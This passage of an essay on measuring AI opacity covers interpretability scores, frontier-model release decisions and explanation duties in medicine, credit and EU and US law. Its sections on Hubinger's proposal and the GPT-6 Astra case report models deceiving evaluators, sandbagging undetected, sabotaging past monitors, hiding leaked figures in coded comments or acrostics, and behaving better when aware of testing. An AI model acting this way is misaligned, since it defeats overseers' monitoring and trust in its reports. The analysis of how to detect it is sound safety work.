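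Yavuz found a similar problem in a small Qwen model that chose between two possible capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The right answer's lead depended on these neurons being active, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city. An index that gave points for a large causal effect would have counted them as part of the explanation.

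Hu and colleagues cite the finding that individual SAE features may change between seeds while the region they cover stays the same. Researchers might therefore get more reliable results by scoring the region instead of each feature.

### The case for a single score

Despite these problems, a single score would be useful. Barez and colleagues complain that incompatible metrics make it hard to compare methods or measure progress. With a fixed test, researchers could see whether this year's methods beat last year's. Someone choosing between two models could compare them without studying dozens of measures, and a company that had to publish its score would have a reason to improve it. A formula chosen in advance would also stop companies from reporting only their most flattering result.

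If researchers use the same models, inputs and baselines each time, a rise in the combined score from 60 to 70 can be a sign of progress, even if nobody can say what 70 means on its own. The comparison is much weaker when the models have different designs or the explanations use different units.

### The case against it

Once a score matters, people have a reason to raise it in ways that don't improve anyone's understanding. A company could choose a lower baseline, test easier inputs or concentrate on the part of the index that is easiest to improve. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that two common scores for explanations can rise without any change in the explanations or the model's predictions. An average can also hide a failure. Scores of 90, 90, 90, 90 and 0 on five dimensions average 72, even if the zero means that nobody can use the explanation.

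A high score can also create false confidence. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no circuit for deception, though such a circuit could be in the other 70%. Raising the coverage to 95% would help, but the gaps may fall on the inputs that matter most, as they did with the scrambled request for malware. Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly where the team looked, for example among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores.

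These objections are much more serious for a verdict on a particular model than for a research benchmark. A benchmark that rewards the wrong thing can waste researchers' time, but people who rely on a misleading verdict may use a model they should have kept testing.

### Reporting a profile

The alternative to a single number is a profile that lists the measures separately. A useful entry would include the average, a high percentile, the worst case found, and how hard the researchers searched for it.

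Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many random inputs this takes. With 1,049 inputs, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. A bound on the 99.9th percentile that holds with 99.9% probability requires 31,236 inputs. These numbers are manageable, but even the second bound doesn't cover the worst 1 in 1,000 inputs. Random sampling could easily miss a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 inputs, so researchers also have to search deliberately for bad cases.

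For some models, a proof can replace part of the search. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as robust if

‖circuit's output − model's output‖ ≤ δ for every input in Z,

where δ is the largest difference allowed and Z can be a continuous region around each test example. This covers infinitely many inputs, including the worst ones in the region. But the guarantee applies to one fixed set of replacement activations, and it doesn't cover a trigger outside Z.

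A profile should also show how much the explanation depends on the analyst's choices. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that guarantees a circuit will stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset, partly by leaving some components undecided. This deals with one source of instability, but a stable circuit can still be wrong.

Mahale proposes listing every setting that a competent analyst could defend, running them all, and reporting the share that leads to the most common conclusion. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the settings would have to agree, but only 41.1% did for the indirect-object circuits. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide which setting is right. But an analyst could raise the share by listing only settings that tend to agree, so someone else should check the list.

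Profiles take a lot of resources to produce, and Barez and colleagues warn that measuring all five dimensions may be too demanding for large studies. Profiles also leave the reader with a choice that a single score would hide. If one model has the better average and another has the better worst case, the right choice depends on how much harm a rare failure would do.

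## Decisions to release frontier models

Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough. The developer could refuse to release any model that misses a fixed score on a measure of opacity, or it could weigh the score alongside other evidence. Recent assessments take the second approach, but an early proposal was much closer to the first.

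### A required level of understanding

Evan Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, proposed that developers should have to show both that a powerful model behaves well and that they understand it. Even if a model deceives its testers, Hubinger thinks tests of behaviour can still measure what it is able to do, because developers can train it directly on a task until it shows its full ability. Training can't reveal the model's aims in the same way, because a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims already gives the answers that training rewards.

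Testers who look for deception may therefore face a model that is good at hiding it. Hubinger suspects that catching such a model could be harder than training one that doesn't deceive. The proposal also addresses incentives, because companies would have little reason to look further if passing behavioural tests came to mean that a model was safe.

Under the proposal, evaluators would judge whether a developer can explain what kind of model it has trained and why training produced it. The more capable the model, the more the developer would have to explain. Hubinger would keep behavioural tests as well, partly because they might catch the first deceptive model, which researchers could then study.

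The main difficulty was that nobody knew how to test a developer's understanding. Hubinger wanted a test that accepts any method, demands enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and covers the worst case instead of an average over a narrow set of inputs. (A few months later, in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger did describe the evaluations as "mechanistic".) The candidates available in 2023 all fell short:

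- Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the claim that every part of the model matters for everything it does.
- Auditing games, in which researchers try to tell models apart or find their flaws, test the researchers' tools. They don't show how well anyone understands one particular model.
- Predicting a model's behaviour doesn't require understanding it, since a developer could train a similar model and watch what it does. Success on available tests may also be no guide to the cases that matter, because a deceptive model could wait for a signal that testers can't produce.

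Later measures solve parts of the problem, but only for small models. VPD penalises every part of the weights in use, so an explanation can no longer get a perfect score by treating everything as important, and compact proofs cover the worst case. Predicting whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour is closer to what Hubinger wanted, but the explanations Karvonen and colleagues tried did not help with such predictions.

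Monitorability scores and opaque serial depth work for frontier models. But a developer could get good results on both without knowing why training gave the model its aims, so neither could serve as Hubinger's requirement.

Hubinger also suggested two partial tests that need no general measure. One would require a developer to explain exactly why each past failure happened. The other would require the developer to fix a failure only by removing training data, which would show that it knew where the behaviour came from. Retraining a frontier model for every failure would cost far too much, so the second test would need a cheaper approximation. The first is more practical, but it comes too late if a failure is irreversible.

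### Interpretability as supporting evidence

Developers have begun to write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aerospace and nuclear companies have long used them. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 along these lines. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about this work, the team identified nine routes to harm and wrote a couple of pages on each, arguing from the evidence that the risk was low.

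That case relied partly on transparency. Anthropic used Opus 4's similarity to earlier models as evidence against encoded reasoning, in which a model's text carries a meaning that readers can't see. This kind of argument is weaker when a new model differs sharply from its predecessors, for example in its architecture.

In February 2026, Anthropic tried several interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. These included attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. In a separate report, Anthropic judged the risk that Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions to be "very low but not negligible". It based this judgment partly on the claims that the alignment assessment, including the interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous,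 coherent goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals.

Finding no dangerous goals in a model is reassuring only if the methods used would probably have found them had they been there. Neither the fraction of variance explained nor the completeness of an attribution graph measures that probability. Researchers could estimate it better by planting dangerous goals in test models and counting how often the same methods find them.

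Later assessments used interpretability to investigate particular behaviours. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises this work in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers found activation patterns that corresponded to emotions. Strengthening the patterns for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while strengthening those for negative emotions made such actions rarer. The researchers also had a model describe activations in words, and relied on concepts that appeared consistently across many tokens.

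In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. This evidence is useful because it is often impossible to tell from a model's actions alone whether it made a mistake or knowingly broke a rule, and the two may need different remedies.

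In September, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It did so because of incidents involving models, not because of a score for how well anyone understood the models. In all these assessments, interpretability served as supporting evidence, not as a threshold that models had to meet.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

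OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 despite finding that its monitorability had fallen substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) justifies the release by citing alignment tests, in which Astra respected safety and security restrictions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap mostly closed, but remained in one test about destructive actions and one about health questions.

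Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but in one test this was because Astra was worse at concealment. Both models leaked confidential figures in that test. Astra hid them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods, such as acrostics. OpenAI found no less intent to conceal in Astra.

OpenAI also told Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without triggering the most urgent alert. A specialised monitor that saw both actions and reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit is less reassuring for a model that can do much more without writing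 out its reasoning.

Part of the evidence that Astra was better aligned than Sol came from a simulation in which both models continued the same 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. Some of the difference could be because the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. But if it caught 80% of Sol's serious cases, the two models would have misbehaved equally often only if it caught about 37% of Astra's. Such a large drop seems unlikely, especially since many flagged actions, such as deleting data, were visible without the chain of thought.

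Astra may have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In cases where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But OpenAI identified this awareness by reading the chain of thought, which had become less informative.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had the same problem. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period. This is close to the situation Hubinger worried about, in which developers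 rely on behaviour but find it harder to tell whether that behaviour is sincere.

OpenAI requires models to pass alignment tests before it uses them internally, but it didn't set a minimum monitorability score for releasing Astra. It now says that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It gave no figure for that limit, so outsiders can't check whether the company respects it.

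### Proposals for disclosure

Researchers had asked for clearer reporting well before Astra. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the readability of reasoning a fragile opportunity for AI safety. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they asked developers to publish monitorability results and methods in system cards, and to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki co-wrote the paper.

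The Frontier Model Forum made similar recommendations in January 2026. It wants developers to use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. For example, a developer might reject a change that slightly improves a model but makes its reasoning much harder to read. The Forum also prefers architectures that need written reasoning, but it accepts that other considerations may override any of this advice. It doesn't say how much performance a developer should give up to keep reasoning readable.

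In July 2026, Davies and Guest proposed a more specific set of disclosures at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Their paper, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommends giving outside experts access to the raw chain of thought and reporting four indicators:

- **Naturalness:** how easily people can follow the text.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used.
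- **Detection:** how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitoring system.
- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone.

A November revision of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) added information about architecture to the access requirement, because a model may still write out its reasoning when it no longer needs to. The revision also specified a scale for naturalness from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).

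Davies and Bearman's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rated all three as fully disclosing uplift and only partly disclosing every other indicator. They conclude that reporting the full set of indicators is feasible because at least one company has reported each one. That seems a little optimistic, since a partial report might cover only one kind of unfaithful reasoning. The companies also use different tests, so nobody can tell from their reports whether Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon is easier to monitor than Astra.

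A safety case that relies on written reasoning needs all of the indicators, because each depends on the one before it. If a model has to write out 90% of its harmful plans, the text reveals 90% of those, and the monitor notices 80% of what the text reveals, then the monitor catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, of all the plans. A company that published only the 80% figure would make its monitoring look considerably better than it is. The monitor also has to be running. OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but it wasn't running on them.

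In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that companies publish the approximate range of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The range would include research prototypes that a company never plans to release. Outsiders could then learn how architecture affects monitorability before a design becomes widespread, and a company can abandon a bad design more easily while it is still a prototype.

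Outside evaluators would verify the figures, but they might not need to see the designs. Redwood Research suggests that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements could be enough. Companies would also share evidence about monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and let third parties run their own experiments. Each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky and what evidence would show that a model using one of them is still monitorable.

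### The costs of openness

The most obvious risk of disclosure is the loss of trade secrets. Competitors could train their own models on raw chains of thought, and information about an architecture could help them copy it. Davies and Bearman cite Anthropic's statement that it would generally seek to share architectural information highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that such information carries a high risk of accidental leaks. Raw reasoning can also contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers.

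Publishing every chain of thought could make the text less useful. The Frontier Model Forum advises against recommending publication because developers might feel pressure to train models to produce reasoning that looks good to the public.

Lost performance may be a greater obstacle than secrecy. Reasoning in activations could make models faster or more capable, so a company that avoids it may fall behind competitors that use it. Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure could reassure each company that its competitors are accepting the same loss of performance. It could also make declining monitorability bad for a company's reputation. Astra is evidence that this pressure has limits, because OpenAI disclosed the model's decline in monitorability, attracted heavy criticism and released it anyway.

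Companies that have signed Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already send regulators a report by the time a model reaches the market, according to TNW. The report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help outsiders check a company's tests, but they can't show reasoning that the model never wrote down.

### When depth triples and monitorability holds steady

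A developer could use the measures together when deciding whether to release a model. In a hypothetical case, the developer changes the 60-layer model from the earlier example so that it runs through all its layers three times for each token. Its opaque serial depth rises from 5,160 to 15,480. A monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of honest work both before and after the change, so the monitorability score stays at 0.72.

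The depth figure supports the claim that the new design allows hidden reasoning chains up to three times as long. The extra steps come from learned layers, so they could perform useful computation, but the figure doesn't show that the model uses them for hidden planning. The figure is a good reason to test a prototype early.

The steady score instead supports the claim that the monitor can still answer the test's questions about how the model behaves under test conditions, and even that claim is approximate. If each version was tested on 200 cases of misbehaviour, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two catch rates is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could have fallen from 80% to 73%.

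The score also depends on the choice of tasks. Both versions may solve short tasks without writing anything and need to write a lot for very long ones. The extra depth is most likely to matter for tasks in between, which the old version had to work through in text but the new one may not have to. If the test contains few of these, the score could stay the same even though the model has gained a worrying ability.

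The developer would need several kinds of further evidence:

1. **A fair comparison.** The developer should train both designs on the same data, then compare them at their normal settings and with reasoning of equal length. As Astra showed, equal lengths can hide the fact that a model now writes less.
2. **Ability without written reasoning.** Redwood Research suggests comparing this with overall ability. If earlier models gained 5 points without written reasoning for every 10 points overall, and the new design gains 15 for the same 10, it is increasing hidden reasoning three times as fast as usual.
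3. **Deliberate attempts to evade the monitor.** Testers could start with a simple instruction, then search for better prompts, and finally train a copy of the model to evade detection. If the monitor's catch rate falls from 80% to 30% after this training, the steady score reflected what the model tends to do, not what it can do.
4. **An outside check.** Independent evaluators should repeat the main tests and look at real cases of misbehaviour, paying most attention to large steps of reasoning that never appeared in the text.

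If ability without written reasoning rises no faster than usual and the monitor still catches the trained copies, the developer can reasonably argue that this model is about as easy to monitor as the old one. The argument wouldn't necessarily apply to the next model with the same design, because more training could teach it to use the extra depth better.

If hidden ability rises much faster than usual, a steady monitorability score should not be enough for release. The developer could no longer assume that long plans will appear in the text. The safety case would have to rely on other protections, such as monitoring actions and restricting what the model can access, and the developer would have to show that these work without the chain of thought. If looping the layers improves performance only slightly, the Frontier Model Forum's advice favours keeping the old design.

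## Decisions in medicine, credit and public services

Hospitals, lenders and courts mostly use models far smaller than GPT-6 Astra, each for a particular decision. The model's errors harm patients, applicants or defendants, who had no say in choosing it. Some researchers think opacity is a strong reason not to use a model for such decisions, while others think good test results can outweigh it.

### The argument for interpretable models

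Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models, which developers restrict to a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. When mistakes are costly, people need to see how a model reaches its outputs, so that they can find errors and allow for anything the model leaves out.
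2. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, people could use the explanation and discard the model.
3. An interpretable model can usually be about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. People should therefore use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin supports the first premise with COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter 1% of them incorrectly, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With a model that needs only two pieces, the figure would be about 2%.

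An explanation that imitates a model and agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of cases, and even one that always agrees may use different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica imitated COMPAS with a simpler model that used race, and then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the imitation could have matched COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS never used race directly.

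This premise is too strong if it is meant to cover every explanation. The statement "COMPAS ignores the current charge" is far from a full account of the program, but it is true and would help a judge. A partial explanation like this can be faithful as long as nobody mistakes it for a complete one.

The third premise matters most, because without it, following the argument would mean accepting more mistakes for the sake of clarity. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project on failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them significantly improved the predictions.

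These examples use tables of meaningful inputs, such as age. The case is weaker for images and text, where neural networks have a large advantage, though Rudin says developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability well known. Even with tables, simpler models can be less accurate. On Molnar and colleagues' wine ratings, the simplest model had a noticeably larger error than the best one.

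Choosing a model for a particular task does not require knowing whether interpretable models are usually as accurate as opaque ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people never try to build an interpretable model, and advises always aiming for one that is as accurate as the opaque alternative. This is good advice either way, because trying shows how much accuracy, if any, the interpretable model would lose on that task.

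### The argument from reliability

The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models in a 2019 essay on medical decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. London's argument can be set out in the same way as Rudin's:

1. The main purpose of a medical decision is to help the patient.
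2. Doctors may rightly use a treatment that nobody understands if careful tests show that it works.
3. Theories about how diseases and treatments work are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is a poor substitute for such tests.
4. Doctors may therefore use an opaque model if careful tests show that it is accurate for the task.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors can be justified in believing a model's output if the process that produced it is reliable. They list four sources of evidence for reliability: checks that the software works as intended, tests of whether small changes upset the results, the track record of similar methods, and expert knowledge. They add that explaining an opaque model with another algorithm only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the second algorithm is trustworthy. They also distinguish believing an output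 from acting on it, since a reliable prediction that surgery will add two years to a patient's life doesn't settle whether the patient would want the surgery.

The best reply to London, Durán and Jongsma is that a model can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used proprietary model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. The developer had reported 76–83%, but they found 63%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

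This weakens the comparison with drugs. Aspirin works in much the same way in every hospital, while a model may depend on local habits, such as which blood tests doctors order and when. Regulators also usually require randomised trials of new drugs, whereas developers often test models only on old records. But Wong and colleagues exposed the sepsis model's problem by testing it, without understanding how it worked. The case therefore supports testing a model wherever people will use it, and repeating the tests when conditions change.

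A third view puts more weight on the people who use the model. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people with good judgment and a basic knowledge of a system can use it responsibly without fully understanding it. They write mainly about the military but think the argument extends to medicine. In one of their examples, an opaque program flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard checks the video and sees no weapon. The guard can catch the error because the video shows whether the person is armed. A doctor who receives a patient's risk of dying within a year can't check it directly, so judgment offers less protection.

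### Whether explanations improve decisions

The best reply to Rudin's opponents would be evidence that seeing a model's reasoning helps people catch its mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some clinicians saw only an AI model's predictions, while the others also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

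The researchers deliberately biased some predictions. For example, one version of the model always gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Normal predictions | +2.9 |
| Normal predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
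| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations did little to protect clinicians from the biased model. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The extra gain with the normal model was also small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

Rudin had warned that this kind of highlighting shows which part of an image a model uses but not how the model uses it. Rudin's paper includes a picture for which the highlighting is almost the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The study of clinicians is evidence against adding such explanations to an opaque model, but it doesn't test Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models instead, because no participant used one. It also used written cases, and clinicians might behave differently with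 real patients.

### Duties to explain in the EU

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. The accompanying instructions must state the system's accuracy and the measures used to assess it, but Article 13 sets no minimum level of transparency and doesn't specify how to measure it.

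Article 13 does not apply yet. An amendment published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. For AI in products such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply. According to the law firm Cooley, the delay was mainly because technical standards weren't ready, so companies would have had to show compliance without knowing the benchmarks.

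The second provision, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, gives anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right starts on 2 August 2026, which is also the Act's general starting date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the right covers only systems that count as high-risk under Annex III, and the rules for classifying them don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what a rejected applicant can demand before then.

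The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An older right under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may go further. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but that sending her a complex formula would not. Explaining a result this way comes close to meeting Beisbart's strict standard of understanding, though only for one person's case and not for the whole model.

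### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. The text quoted by BankersOnline rules out telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

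The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
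|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 38 | 45 |
| Debt | 12 | 30 | 22 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 9 | 10 |

A credit applicant's rejection can have two acceptable main reasons, even when the scoring system is completely transparent. One rejected applicant is 18 points short on debt and 8 on income compared with people who just passed, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the same person is 15 points short on income and 10 on debt, so income is the main reason.

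A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so the lender needs another way to identify the factors that counted against the applicant, perhaps by measuring each input's influence. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the period was too short. A lender could therefore meet the requirement with a largely opaque model, as long as it can identify the factors correctly. A lender that can't do this doesn't meet the requirement, even if its model is more accurate.

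According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB said explicitly in a 2022 circular that a lender could not justify breaking the rules on the grounds that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular among the documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal didn't repeal the underlying regulation, and the NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the CFPB did not question the guidance's conclusions in its withdrawal notice.

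Another change may make opacity more important in discrimination disputes. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that, since 21 July 2026, the regulation no longer includes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. Someone who invokes Regulation B therefore can't rely on unequal approval rates alone, and may have to show how a lender's model treats people.

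### Banking and medical supervisors

US bank supervisors have relaxed their general guidance on models. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced guidance from 2011, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following it.

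The banking regulators' guidance on model risk management does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving," as quoted in American Banker. It covers other AI models, such as a neural network that predicts defaults, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) suggests that supervisors could let banks use less explainable models that perform better, provided there are adequate safeguards. The paper comes from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. When a model calculates how much capital a bank must hold against losses, one safeguard is an output floor. Suppose the standard method requires $100 million, an opaque model calculates $60 million, and the floor is 70% of the standard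 requirement. The bank must then hold $70 million. The floor sets a numerical limit on how much a bank can gain by relying on the model, but not on how opaque the model may be.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts in Canada and the UK published joint principles on transparency in June 2024. They recommend telling users about a medical device's purpose, development and performance, but about its logic only "when available". Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device, but only if doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. A company can still sell software that fails this condition, but it has to follow the rules for medical devices.

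None of these rules sets a numerical limit on opacity or requires the explainability score that Sovrano and Vitali proposed partly for legal impact assessments. Legislators would have trouble choosing a limit, since an applicant, a doctor and a bank examiner each need to know different things about a model.

### A scale for transparency

The nearest thing to an official scale is IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems that the engineering organisation IEEE approved in 2021. It grades transparency separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Level 0 means no transparency. For users, the higher levels are roughly:

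1. The system comes with a manual that explains what it does in typical situations.
2. Users can also practise with interactive training material.
3. Users can ask the system why it has just done something and get an immediate answer.
4. Users can ask what the system would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanations to the user's needs.

A robot might reach level 4 for users but only level 1 for accident investigators if it answers questions well but records very little. The standard keeps these grades separate, consistent with the view that opacity depends on who is asking. The levels are ranked, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. Moving from level 1 to level 2 may require only a few training videos, while moving from level 2 to level 3 requires adding a new ability to the robot, so averaging the levels would make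 little sense.

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour. But its transparency levels describe which explanations a system provides, not how closely they match its calculations, so a system with a high level still needs a test of faithfulness. The standard also sets no general minimum, so a hospital that uses it has to decide which level it needs for each stakeholder group.

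### Proving fault after an accident

Opacity can also make it harder for victims to get compensation. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe three legal routes. Under fault-based liability, the victim has to prove that someone was careless and that this caused the harm. Under product liability, the victim has to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that a risk for which someone is responsible led to harm. Opacity is mainly a problem for the first two.

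In one imagined case, a delivery drone landing in a garden hits a child who runs towards it, then crashes into a parked car. An expert working for the family would first check whether the drone had detected the child. If the drone keeps a list of moving obstacles and the child isn't on it, that is evidence of a defect. If the child is on the list, the expert would look at the planned route and the commands to the rotors to find out why the drone didn't turn away.

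But the drone might use a single network that turns sensor readings directly into rotor commands. The expert would then have no list of obstacles to check, and might only be able to show that certain conditions often accompany accidents. The manufacturer could show that the same drone would have aborted the landing safely in slightly different weather. An average opacity score would help little, since the family needs to know what happened in a few particular seconds. Detailed logs would be more useful, but often only the manufacturer has them.

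Strict liability would help the family, but it may leave the delivery company with the same problem. If the company tried to recover what it paid from the drone's manufacturer, it would have to prove a defect itself.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect or its link to the harm is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the company proves otherwise. This gives companies a reason to keep good records and understand their products, because a company that can't explain an accident will find it hard to rebut the presumption.

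### A hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients a year, of whom 100 become seriously ill. It can use a scorecard that doctors can read, which identifies 85 of the 100 in advance, or a neural network that identifies 92. Both give the same number of false alarms.

A 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues describes a choice researchers faced in the 1990s between neural networks and a simpler statistical model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The neural networks were clearly better at this, but the researchers chose the simpler model because a rule-based system trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers feared that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody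 had noticed.

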